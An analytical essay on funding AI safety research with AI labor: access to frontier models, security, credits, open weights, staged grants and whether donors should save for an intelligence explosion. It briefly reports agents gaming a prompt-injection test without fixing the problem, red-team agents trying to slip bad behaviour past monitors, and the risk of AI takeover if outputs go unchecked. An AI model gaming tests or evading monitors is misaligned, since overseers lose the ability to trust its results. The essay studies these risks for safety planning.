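Her worry about companies withholding their best models looks more serious. She expected a company to withhold a model mainly when it had a large lead, but in 2026 two close competitors withheld models because of safety concerns or at the government's request. Investors can press a company to sell a finished product, but that pressure is much weaker if the company thinks the product is dangerous or the government objects.

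Mills also describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and let outsiders use them through products for particular fields, such as science or math. This might help a safety group, depending on what the products allow.

Safeguards already limit which models some outside groups can buy. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has tighter safeguards. These have little effect on most research. On a benchmark of scientific work by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. But researchers who work on hacking or biology may need Mythos, which is open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. Anthropic lists no equivalent program for AI safety researchers. Such a program could help them, because the company has also limited Fable's abilities in frontier AI research, and Cotra notes that a large part of safety research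 looks very similar to ordinary machine learning research.

Policy discussions also overlook nonprofits that want a model to write their code and run their experiments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, discusses access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity defenders. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) comes closer to including these nonprofits by calling for funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

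### Is security the price of access?

Resolution predicts that the best models will often be unavailable to the public for long periods after a company develops them. Even when an AI company wants to help an outside group, it may refuse to share such a model unless the group has invested heavily in security. If a government or another party has a say, the company may not be able to share the model at all.

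Resolution argues that this favors large organizations because many research projects can share one security budget. If adequate security cost $2 million a year (an illustrative figure), a group of 60 would pay about $33,000 per person, a small addition to the roughly $450,000 that each person might cost Resolution. The invented ten-person nonprofit would have to spend two-thirds of its budget on security.

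The argument is plausible. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper for researchers and evaluation companies that need access to closed models, is entirely about the risks of such access and how to reduce them. But the Mythos release suggests that strong security isn't enough. Anthropic chose its partners because they could protect important software, and an alignment group with strong security would not have qualified on that basis.

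Small groups can also rely on a company's own security. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research the same level of access as an employee. METR's study of internal models at four companies is another example. These arrangements suit a single study better than a year of AI labor, because the company must supervise the visitors and can end the arrangement.

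If security becomes a condition of access, a few large groups might be the only outsiders able to use the best models, and the field would have fewer independent teams to check their work. Resolution would like to share its tools for automated research with other groups, but says it doesn't know whether the security requirements would allow this.

### Free credits and paid fellowships

Most researchers will fill out an application form long before they negotiate special access. OpenAI offers credits that nonprofits can use for research but not for running the organization (*Researcher Access Program*; *Researcher Access Program FAQ*). Anthropic offers credits for safety work (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*) and has separate offers for scientists (*Expanding support for scientists*). It also pays fellows to do safety research with its staff as mentors, and *Anthropic Opens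 AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) gives the amounts.

| Program | What it provides | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | Public models only; credits last 12 months and can't move to a new institution; review every three months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Free API credits for safety and alignment research | No unreleased or experimental models; monthly review |
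| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project | High-impact scientific projects, with a focus on biology |
| Anthropic team plan for scientists | Free seats, or $15 a month for five times the usage | One year; 10,000 seats at first |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for compute, and a mentor | Four months on topics that Anthropic considers a priority |

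OpenAI's $1,000 would pay for about 45 agent-hours at the $22 an hour from Anthropic's April study, which is enough to test an idea but too little to plan a year of AI labor around. The $50,000 would pay for almost three projects the size of the April study, but a safety group would have to convince Anthropic that its project belonged in a program designed mainly for biologists. The group would also have to compete for the safety credits, since Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month.

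Anthropic's fellowship is one of the few programs with a published split between people and compute. A fellow's pay is about $16,700 a month, and compute is 47% of the cash cost, compared with at least 28% of Redwood's spending in 2024. Fellows are unusual because Anthropic's staff supervise them at no extra charge and their compute has to cover experiments as well as agents, but the ratio is still a useful reference for a group that runs many experiments. Anthropic has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from the program.

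Google, by contrast, lets anyone download the weights of its Gemma models, as the Future of Life Institute noted in 2025, though these models are weaker than Google's best. The institute also credited OpenAI with a public service that lets customers fine-tune some of its models through trial and error. Gemma and the OpenAI service are both more useful for experiments on models than for AI labor.

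### Studying a company while spending its money

A group that tests a company's models with free credits from that company has a conflict of interest. The company could refuse to renew the credits after a critical report, or the group could soften its report to avoid this. Paid access to unreleased models raises the same concern, because companies choose whether to let outsiders test them. "You have to stay on their good side," one interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

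There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI company taking away a safety group's credits because it disliked the findings. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company can decline to renew credits without saying why, and outsiders would struggle to tell when a group has softened a report to keep its access. Researchers worry about losing access, and OpenAI's FAQ includes an entry for people who think the company banned them because of their research.

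OpenAI requires safety researchers to follow the same usage policies as everyone else and lets them appeal if they think a suspension was a mistake. Appeals protect researchers when an automatic filter mistakes a test for an attack, but they offer less protection in a dispute about a critical finding, because OpenAI decides the appeal. A written promise that findings will not affect access, with an outside body to settle disagreements, would be a stronger safeguard.

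Credits can also influence which questions researchers ask. Anthropic's fellows investigate some of the company's highest-priority safety questions. That is a sensible use of Anthropic's money, and much of the work is useful to everyone. But if young researchers mostly get their start this way, fewer will work on questions that no company wants answered.

This is part of why Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the AI companies, even though joining one would have made it easier to use the best models. They think they "might need to yell" if their research finds only obstacles to making advanced AI safe. They also want to work with the companies where their interests align, so they will have to protect their independence while asking those companies for access to models.

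A group that pays full price doesn't have to worry about losing a donation, and paying may cost less than directors expect. The invented nonprofit spends $120,000 a year, or 4% of its budget, running the models it studies. It could pay for that work in cash and use donated credits, preferably from a company whose models it isn't studying, for ordinary coding. A funder could also pay the bill, as Cotra's already does for many grantees. AI companies that want to donate can do so through a program like the Alignment Project, where Britain's AI Security Institute runs the selection.

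But a paying customer still depends on the seller, which can suspend the account or change or withdraw the model. By default, Anthropic also keeps customers' exchanges with Mythos models for 30 days, and it applied the same rule to Fable 5. It keeps these records to catch misuse, and nothing suggests that it has used them to prepare for criticism. Before starting an especially sensitive study, a group may want to ask who can read its records.

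### How far can open-weight models go?

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and run them on their own hardware. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI in China and Meta in the US had released the weights of their frontier models. A developer that stops releasing new models still can't switch off the copies people already have. Open weights also solve the main problem with owning GPUs, which is that the owner would otherwise need a developer's permission to load a model.

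The best open-weight models are now Chinese. They are some months behind the best models on sale and further behind those that companies keep for internal use. A few months can make a large difference for AI labor. Claude Opus 4.6 had about five times the time horizon of GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier.

Lower prices may not make up for this. In the earlier example, agents cost $22 an hour and each agent-hour replaced a quarter of an hour of human work, so replacing a full hour cost $148. If an open-weight agent cost $4 an hour but replaced only a tenth of an hour, that would rise to $190, assuming the same review time per agent-hour. Open models make more sense for short, routine tasks on which they do nearly as well as the leading models.

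Open models are often the better choice for experiments on models. A researcher who wants to look inside a model, change its weights or retrain it needs more access than an ordinary API provides. Small open models were good enough for most of Anthropic's own August study. Other researchers can also repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is hard if a company has withdrawn the original. Some need very little hardware, and in November Willison wrote about running one with 27 billion parameters on his laptop.

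Other research needs the strongest models. A group that wants to know whether Claude deceives its users has to test Claude. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, an earlier study of what researchers need, found that some had dropped projects on behavior that appears only in the most capable models, because they couldn't get suitable access. Many other evaluations required only sending a model questions and reading its answers, which any paying customer can do once the model is on sale.

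A group that relies on a closed model for AI labor can prepare a fallback at modest cost. It can keep its instructions, code and records in a form that works with several models, and occasionally run a few of its usual tasks on an open model. It would then know how much its work would slow down and which projects would have to stop if the closed model became unavailable.

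## Should funders reserve large sums for AI labor, and when should they spend them?

A group that relies on AI labor needs a funder to pay for it. If agents could do most research tasks, a nonprofit with ten employees might be able to use $100 million of compute a year. A funder that thinks this is plausible has to decide whether to reserve money for it, and for how long.

### Cotra's case for paying for inference

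Cotra thinks foundations should prepare to pay for inference much as they now pay researchers. She told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety plans that they will rely more on AI as it improves. She expects AI to outperform the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer, probably in the early 2030s. A foundation that still put 80% of its grants into salaries at that point would be paying for a slower way to do much of the same research.

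Her case depends on whether people can trust what the AIs produce. Checking everything slows the research down. But if people stop checking before they have good reason to trust the AIs, she warns, they give the AIs the power to take over. For a funder, a large inference budget is therefore only as useful as the methods for verifying the results.

If a foundation kept separate accounts for AI labor, as Cotra suggests, it could see whether its grantees were shifting toward AI labor. Suppose it gives $200 million a year, and $8 million of that, or 4%, pays for AI labor. If the share is still 4% two years later, although agents have improved a great deal, the foundation can ask why. Grantees might lack reviewers or have kept their old habits.

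The share of money spent on AI labor can mislead, though, because prices change. If the same work cost a fifth as much, $8 million would buy five times as much AI labor, but the share would still be 4%. A foundation would therefore also need to track agent-hours and, preferably, the human hours they replaced. A fixed target for the share would be risky because grantees could meet it by running agents on unneeded work.

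### A grant that grows from $5 million to $108 million

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, has proposed that funders move much faster by inviting projects that could eventually spend more than $100 million on AI labor for safety. Because he thinks very capable AI may arrive soon, he wants the field to be ready to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year within two or three years. Higher salaries and faster hiring would help, but he doesn't think they could absorb that much money in time.

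An applicant would first describe a pipeline, a largely automated process that turns compute into safety results. The funder and the applicant would then agree on how to measure those results and what evidence would justify a larger grant. By default, the evidence would be a graph of that measure against spending. If the line kept rising, the funder would quickly make the next, larger grant.

Hobbhahn's example has three grants. The last column below, which is not part of his proposal, shows how much review the staff could give each agent-hour if all the staff money went to reviewers at $150 an hour and all the compute money went to agents at $22 an hour.

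| Step | Staff and overhead | Compute | Total | Staff share | Review available per agent-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First grant | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million | 40% | 5.9 minutes |
| Second grant | $4 million | $10 million | $14 million | 29% | 3.5 minutes |
| Third grant | $8 million | $100 million | $108 million | 7% | 42 seconds |

Funding for staff grows fourfold while funding for compute grows 33-fold. The first grant covers almost exactly the six minutes of review per agent-hour assumed in the earlier cost comparison. At the third step, that much review would take about 280 full-time reviewers, but the $8 million for staff would pay for about 33. Cheaper agents would make the shortage worse, because the same $100 million would buy more work to check.

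The third grant therefore makes sense only for work that programs or other models can mostly check. In Anthropic's August study, reviewing only the five best methods for reducing deception would still have taken just over a minute per agent-hour.

Hobbhahn's preferred projects mostly fit this description. He is most confident about monitoring, in which one model watches another for harmful actions. A "red team" of agents tries to get bad behavior past the monitor, while a "blue team" improves the monitor. The share of attacks the monitor catches provides a score. He also suggests agents that search for dangerous behavior in other models by testing them from outside or examining their internals.

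He is much less sure about conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for an AI to scheme against its developers. In his experience, models produce poor ideas here and don't seem to try very hard. He would fund some attempts anyway because the topic is so important, but he expects many to fail at the first step. The papers that reviewers rejected in the study by Kirgis and colleagues support this expectation.

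Apollo Research could benefit from such a program, since it is building a monitoring product around its own research. Hobbhahn wants companies to be eligible as well as nonprofits, if they spend the money on the agreed project and publish enough detail to benefit the public. He presented the idea as his own opinion, not Apollo's.

One advantage of Hobbhahn's design over most large grants is that its larger grants depend on results. Resolution's extra $52 million, by contrast, depends on its hiring and compute needs. Under Hobbhahn's design, a group that hired quickly and used many tokens would get no more money if its research had stopped improving.

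### What if the measure is gamed?

A pipeline can raise its score without making anything safer. In Anthropic's August study, agents working on a single prompt injection test found a way to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. A funder that had agreed to judge progress by that test alone would have seen scores rise steeply and paid for the next step.

Hobbhahn accepts that this could happen. He would look for measures that are harder to game, and if every measure for a project could be gamed, he would see that as a good reason to stop it. This is a reasonable reply for the first grant, since $5 million is not a terrible price for learning that an approach doesn't work.

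But it assumes that someone notices. The grantee wants the next grant and the funder wants a success, so neither has much reason to look hard for flaws in a measure they chose together. An outside team could write a hidden test for each step and run it only after the grantee had submitted its results. Good results on a hidden test, like those in the August study, are much better evidence than a rising score on a known one. Even if the test cost ten times the estimated cost of checking all of that study's benchmarks, it would use no more than 3% of the first grant.

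Some measures can also rise without being gamed, even as each extra dollar buys less. One of Hobbhahn's examples is the number of seriously misaligned features that a pipeline finds inside a model, with an expert judging whether they are distinct and important. Suppose a $3 million run finds 300 of them and a $10 million run finds 800. The first 300 cost $10,000 each, and the next 500 cost $14,000 each. If the same pattern continued, a $100 million run would find about 5,200, and those beyond the first 800 would cost about $20,000 each.

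Those returns would look healthy on a graph even if a developer could fix the most dangerous problems after the first 300 and most of the later ones were minor variations. Before paying for the third step, the funder would need to know what developers had changed because of the earlier results. Hobbhahn wants successful projects to lead to changes at AI companies, but he puts this after the $108 million grant. It would be safer to ask for at least one such change before the grant.

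### Thirty times more money than organizations can use?

Grants of this size matter more because the field is not short of money. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI safety and philanthropy, estimated before Anthropic went public that almost $100 billion was available for AI safety, mostly from the company's shareholders. He put the field's spending at about $1 billion a year and concluded that there was roughly 30 times as much money as safety organizations could use.

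The ratio depends heavily on how fast the money grows before it is spent. Stein-Perlman estimates that spending $1 billion a year for eight years would take only about $2 billion today, which holds if investments double every year. The table shows how the ratio changes without that growth, and with a lower estimate of $40 billion that he attributes to someone else he considers reasonable.

| Eight years of support for organizations | Money needed today | If $100 billion is available | If $40 billion is available |
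|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 billion a year, with investments doubling yearly | $2 billion | 50 times | 20 times |
| $1 billion a year, with no growth | $8 billion | 12.5 times | 5 times |
| $2 billion a year, with no growth | $16 billion | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |

Thirtyfold is therefore toward the high end, but a surplus remains under all of these assumptions. Spending has also risen since he made the estimate, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend more than his figure this year. Most of the wealth is still on paper, and many of its owners have not yet given it away.

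More money for existing groups would probably buy less and less. Stein-Perlman thinks the opportunities still open are already several times worse than the average current grant, and that doubling the field's spending would roughly halve the effectiveness of the next grant. AI labor interests him because it is one of the few things that might absorb almost any amount of money.

Even if AI labor turns out to be important, Stein-Perlman doubts that this alone shows funders could spend $10 billion or more on it well. At $22 per agent-hour, $10 billion would keep about 52,000 agents running day and night for a year. Reviewing each agent-hour for six minutes would take more than 28,000 full-time reviewers, far more people than the field employs. Funders could spend that much only if AI did nearly all the checking, so they would again face Cotra's problem of when to trust it.

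Because he expects much more money later, he thinks philanthropists should spend more now, while good people and projects still lack funding.

### MacAskill's case for waiting

Will MacAskill, a philosopher and senior research fellow at Forethought, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for large donors. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast episode from July 2026, he argued for saving most philanthropic money to spend during the intelligence explosion, a possible period in which AI does most of the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast.

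He expects donors who invest in AI to earn extraordinary returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times their money, because he thinks the market has not accounted for the possibility of such rapid progress. Over four years, a tenfold return means growth of about 78% a year, and a hundredfold return means more than tripling every year.

He also expects a dollar to accomplish more later. Organizations now struggle to grow because good people are hard to find, hire and manage. An AI that could fully replace a researcher would remove this limit, since a funder could pay for a thousand more copies as easily as for ten. Donors could direct the copies toward neglected work, such as biodefense, information security, research into how AI models work, and even population ethics. MacAskill thinks donors who adapt faster than large institutions could find amazing bargains for a time.

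He acknowledges that waiting has risks. A donor's values might change, so he suggests giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation bound by a written constitution. New donors might also fund the best projects first. He thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for people with less to give, who can probably find good uses for all their money today.

The same episode also discusses the danger that spending too much too soon could attract grifters or distort the field. This danger is relevant to Stein-Perlman's advice. If spending doubled in a year and many new groups formed mainly because money was available, funders would have more applications to review and might find it harder to recognize good work.

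In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), published in October, MacAskill and Mia Taylor, a research fellow at Forethought, again discussed the value of buying AI labor during an intelligence explosion. They also argued that wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving. By early December, Forethought had not published a full paper on the argument from its July newsletter.

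### How much to spend before 2030

In a draft that Forethought shared with Manifund, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, according to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), a reply written for Manifund. The reply proposes 30% to 50% instead. A donor with $10 billion would give away $500 million under MacAskill's estimate and $3 billion to $5 billion under the reply's proposal.

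Both sides want donors to keep giving. MacAskill thinks they should fund the good opportunities available now, perhaps a few hundred million dollars' worth a year. Manifund distributes grants, so it has a direct interest in a higher figure. The reply half-jokingly suggests giving Manifund's regranting program $100 million.

American law may prevent some donors from waiting as MacAskill suggests. In Asterisk's July discussion, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich and Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger both noted that private foundations usually have to pay out 5% a year. From August 2026 to the end of 2029, that adds up to about 17%. A donor who wanted to spend only 5% over that period would have to keep most of the money outside a foundation or use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with no yearly minimum.

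Reich calls these funds a scandal because donors get the whole tax benefit at once, while charities may wait indefinitely for the money. Berger is less worried because his impression is that the funds pay out about 20% a year on average. Still, any plan to save carries a similar risk. Wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year, so some donors who intend to wait for a better moment may never give the money.

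Reich also thinks that expecting very advanced AI is a reason to give sooner. If AI makes the world rich within 10 or 20 years, fewer causes may need charity after that. MacAskill has considered this objection too. It applies more to causes such as poverty than to preventing a disaster during the transition, when safety work might be needed most.

### The investment return may cancel out

Carol N agrees that AI investments could do extremely well. But most donors who expect an intelligence explosion, including the staff of AI companies, already have their wealth in AI, so their money will grow too.

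In the reply's example, a donor who spends $1 billion this year provides half of all the philanthropic funding that counts. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year. The donor's share will have fallen from half to 1%.

If impact is proportional to a donor's share, as this simple model assumes, the size of the return doesn't matter, but the arrival of new givers reduces the donor's impact. With a hundredfold return, the donor would have $100 billion and everyone else $10 trillion a year, so the share would again be 1%.

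Proportional impact is a strong assumption, but Stein-Perlman's guess that doubling spending would make the next dollar half as effective gives the same result. The $100 billion a year is harder to accept, because Berger projects $40 billion a year for all causes, not just AI safety. His projection assumes about $400 billion in philanthropic assets and spending of 10% a year, and he stressed to Asterisk that the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

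The model also leaves out the main reason MacAskill gives for waiting, which is that a dollar may buy far more useful work later. A fuller version can include that, along with the chance that the AI labor is for sale at all:

value of a reserved dollar = growth of the donor's money × useful work per dollar × chance of sale ÷ growth of all funding for the cause

The result is relative to a dollar spent now, so anything above $1 favors waiting. In the middle rows below, existing funders provide $2 billion a year today and new donors add another $2 billion, 5% of Berger's $40 billion. The combined $4 billion then grows tenfold to $40 billion, 20 times today's total.

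| Case | Growth of donor's money | Growth of all funding | Useful work per dollar | Chance of sale | Value of $1 reserved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carol N's example | 10 times | 500 times | Same as now | 100% | $0.02 |
| Less new money | 10 times | 20 times | Same as now | 100% | $0.50 |
| Less new money, better AI labor | 10 times | 20 times | 10 times | 100% | $5.00 |
| The same, but AI labor may not be for sale | 10 times | 20 times | 10 times | 50% | $2.50 |
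| The same, with higher returns for everyone | 100 times | 200 times | 10 times | 50% | $2.50 |

The answer is the same in the last two rows, even though the donor earns ten times as much in one of them. The choice between saving and spending therefore depends much less on AI share prices than on how many other donors appear and how productive AI labor becomes. Under Carol N's funding figures, waiting is better than spending now only if AI labor comes to accomplish more than 50 times as much per dollar.

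High returns would still help a donor if others competing for the same projects had not invested in AI. But Carol N doubts that many people who expect an intelligence explosion in 2029 keep their money in cash.

Anthropic went public this autumn, and MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* that "a huge unlock of charitable money" would arrive in stages over the next year (nescio13, 2026, *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*). Stein-Perlman expected the company's staff and investors to have to wait about six months after the listing before they could sell their shares freely. A donor who accepts Manifund's argument therefore has limited time to fund projects before many other donors can.

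AI investments could also fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that the field's established funders, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily exposed to AI, so a crash could reduce many grants at once.

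Another commenter suggested that this might be acceptable, because safety funding would matter less if AI progress had stalled. That is a fair point about money meant for future AI labor, but a nonprofit that has promised salaries for the next two years would still have to pay them. A funder can reduce the problem by keeping money for existing salary commitments in cash or bonds and investing only the reserve for AI labor in AI shares.

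Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy vary too widely for funders to safely plan around a single rate of return. In Cotra's interview with 80,000 Hours, the host described a range from 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year at its peak. Near the low end, AI shares would probably return less than investors expected and agents would not replace researchers, so a donor who had saved for AI labor would have missed several years of ordinary grantmaking.

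### Will there be anything left to buy?

MacAskill's plan requires that donors can hire the best AI when it matters most. Anthropic and OpenAI already have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they may have more reason to keep those models to themselves during an intelligence explosion. In the formula, a 50% chance of being shut out only halves the value of waiting, and large productivity gains could outweigh that loss. But if the critical period lasts only a year or two, a donor who is shut out won't get a second chance.

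Even if funders can buy better AI later, Carol N says that waiting for it and then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Carol N would rather expand the use of AI for good purposes while people still have some control over it. MacAskill, by contrast, has suggested that donors could even let an aligned AI run their foundations.

MacAskill's suggestion depends heavily on the AI being aligned. A donor can safely hand a foundation to an AI only if someone has already found a way to tell whether the AI is trustworthy, and much of the money is meant to pay for finding one. Some alignment spending therefore has to come before the handover, while people can still check the results themselves.

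Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticizes MacAskill's position much more harshly, calling it "bonkers" in a passage quoted in the comments on Carol N's post. He argues that money given later will have far less effect because humanity will either be dead, have already lost, or be winning, and if it is winning, funding will be abundant and the best chances to help will be gone. He adds that investing in AI may speed up the problem. He doesn't object to some hedging or to personal savings.

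He says little about the period MacAskill cares about most, when the outcome is still open and AI can already do the research. A reserve could be extremely useful if that period lasts several years, but if it lasts weeks, a donor could hardly choose projects and sign contracts in time. The point about speeding up AI is probably weaker. When a donor buys existing shares on the stock market, the money goes to the seller, not the company, although strong demand for its shares does make it easier for the company to raise more.

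The two men may also disagree about what the money is for. Carol N suggests that MacAskill values reaching the best futures more than preventing extinction, because he thinks the future could vary enormously in how good it is if humanity survives. A donor with that goal might learn a lot by waiting to see which choices will shape the future, but a donor who mainly wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to act before it can happen.

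### What early spending teaches

Both sides highly value early spending that prepares for later giving. MacAskill says a donor can give as usual, invest in order to give more later, or spend now on projects that will make later giving faster and more effective. He thinks projects of the last kind will often look best. Carol N replies that ordinary giving also does much of this preparation, because new organizations need years to find a useful role and earn people's trust, and funders need practice at telling good grants from bad ones.

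A donor who spends 5% early has 95% left for AI labor, while one who spends 40%, the middle of Manifund's range, has 60%. To achieve as much later, the second donor would need to learn enough from the early spending to make each remaining dollar about 58% more productive. The required gain is 36% at 30% early spending and 90% at 50%. Anything the early grants achieve directly would be an additional benefit.

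An improvement of 58% is plausible because the results of AI labor depend so much on preparation. In the earlier cost comparison, cutting review from 12 to six minutes per agent-hour and doubling the share of work that is usable would reduce the cost of a replaced hour from $208 to $74. Better tests and more experienced reviewers could achieve both. Other donors would benefit too, since anyone can use a published test or hire a researcher whom someone else trained.

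On the other hand, the first few hundred million dollars might buy most of this learning. If funders spent 40% instead of 10%, the additional money would help later AI labor much less than the first 10% if it went to the fifth group working on the same problem. Carol N names other ways to use large sums, such as trying to get wise leaders elected before an intelligence explosion, and notes that the 2026 American election would cost $20 billion. Those may be good uses of money, but they don't make AI labor more productive.

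According to Forethought, MacAskill himself worries that his whole argument could fail because learning to give well on a large scale might require a series of real-world attempts, each building on the last, that no amount of thinking could speed up. If a funder has to make a grant and wait a year to see what happened before it can improve the next one, a million AI researchers won't shorten that wait. Carol N similarly argues that organizations need calendar time, so the two sides disagree mainly about how serious the problem is.

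*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some indirect support for spending early. It models an AI company that divides its compute among safety research, research that makes AI more capable, and service to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces later danger. When the extra compute for safety comes from serving customers, the baseline version of the model moves a larger share of customers' compute at the start than later. In the model, this reallocation lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with.

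These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and they describe a company with a regulator, not a foundation. A company also can't save unused computing time and earn a return on it, as a donor can with money. Gan's result is therefore better evidence of the value of early knowledge than of how much of an endowment to spend.

Staged grants like Hobbhahn's could provide some of that knowledge at a cost either side could accept. Ten first-step grants would cost $50 million. If three of the projects earned the second grant and one earned the third, the total would be $200 million, most of it for the one project with the best evidence. Under MacAskill's 5%, a donor with $10 billion would spend $500 million before 2030, so the grants would use two-fifths of that.

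Funders have reason to start these trials soon because the trials take time. In Hobbhahn's example, the first grant lasts a year, and he thinks the third could follow a few months after the second. A funder that began in January 2027 might know by the end of 2028 whether a pipeline could make good use of $100 million. A funder that waited until AI could replace researchers, perhaps in the early 2030s, would have to run the same trials during the period it had been saving for.
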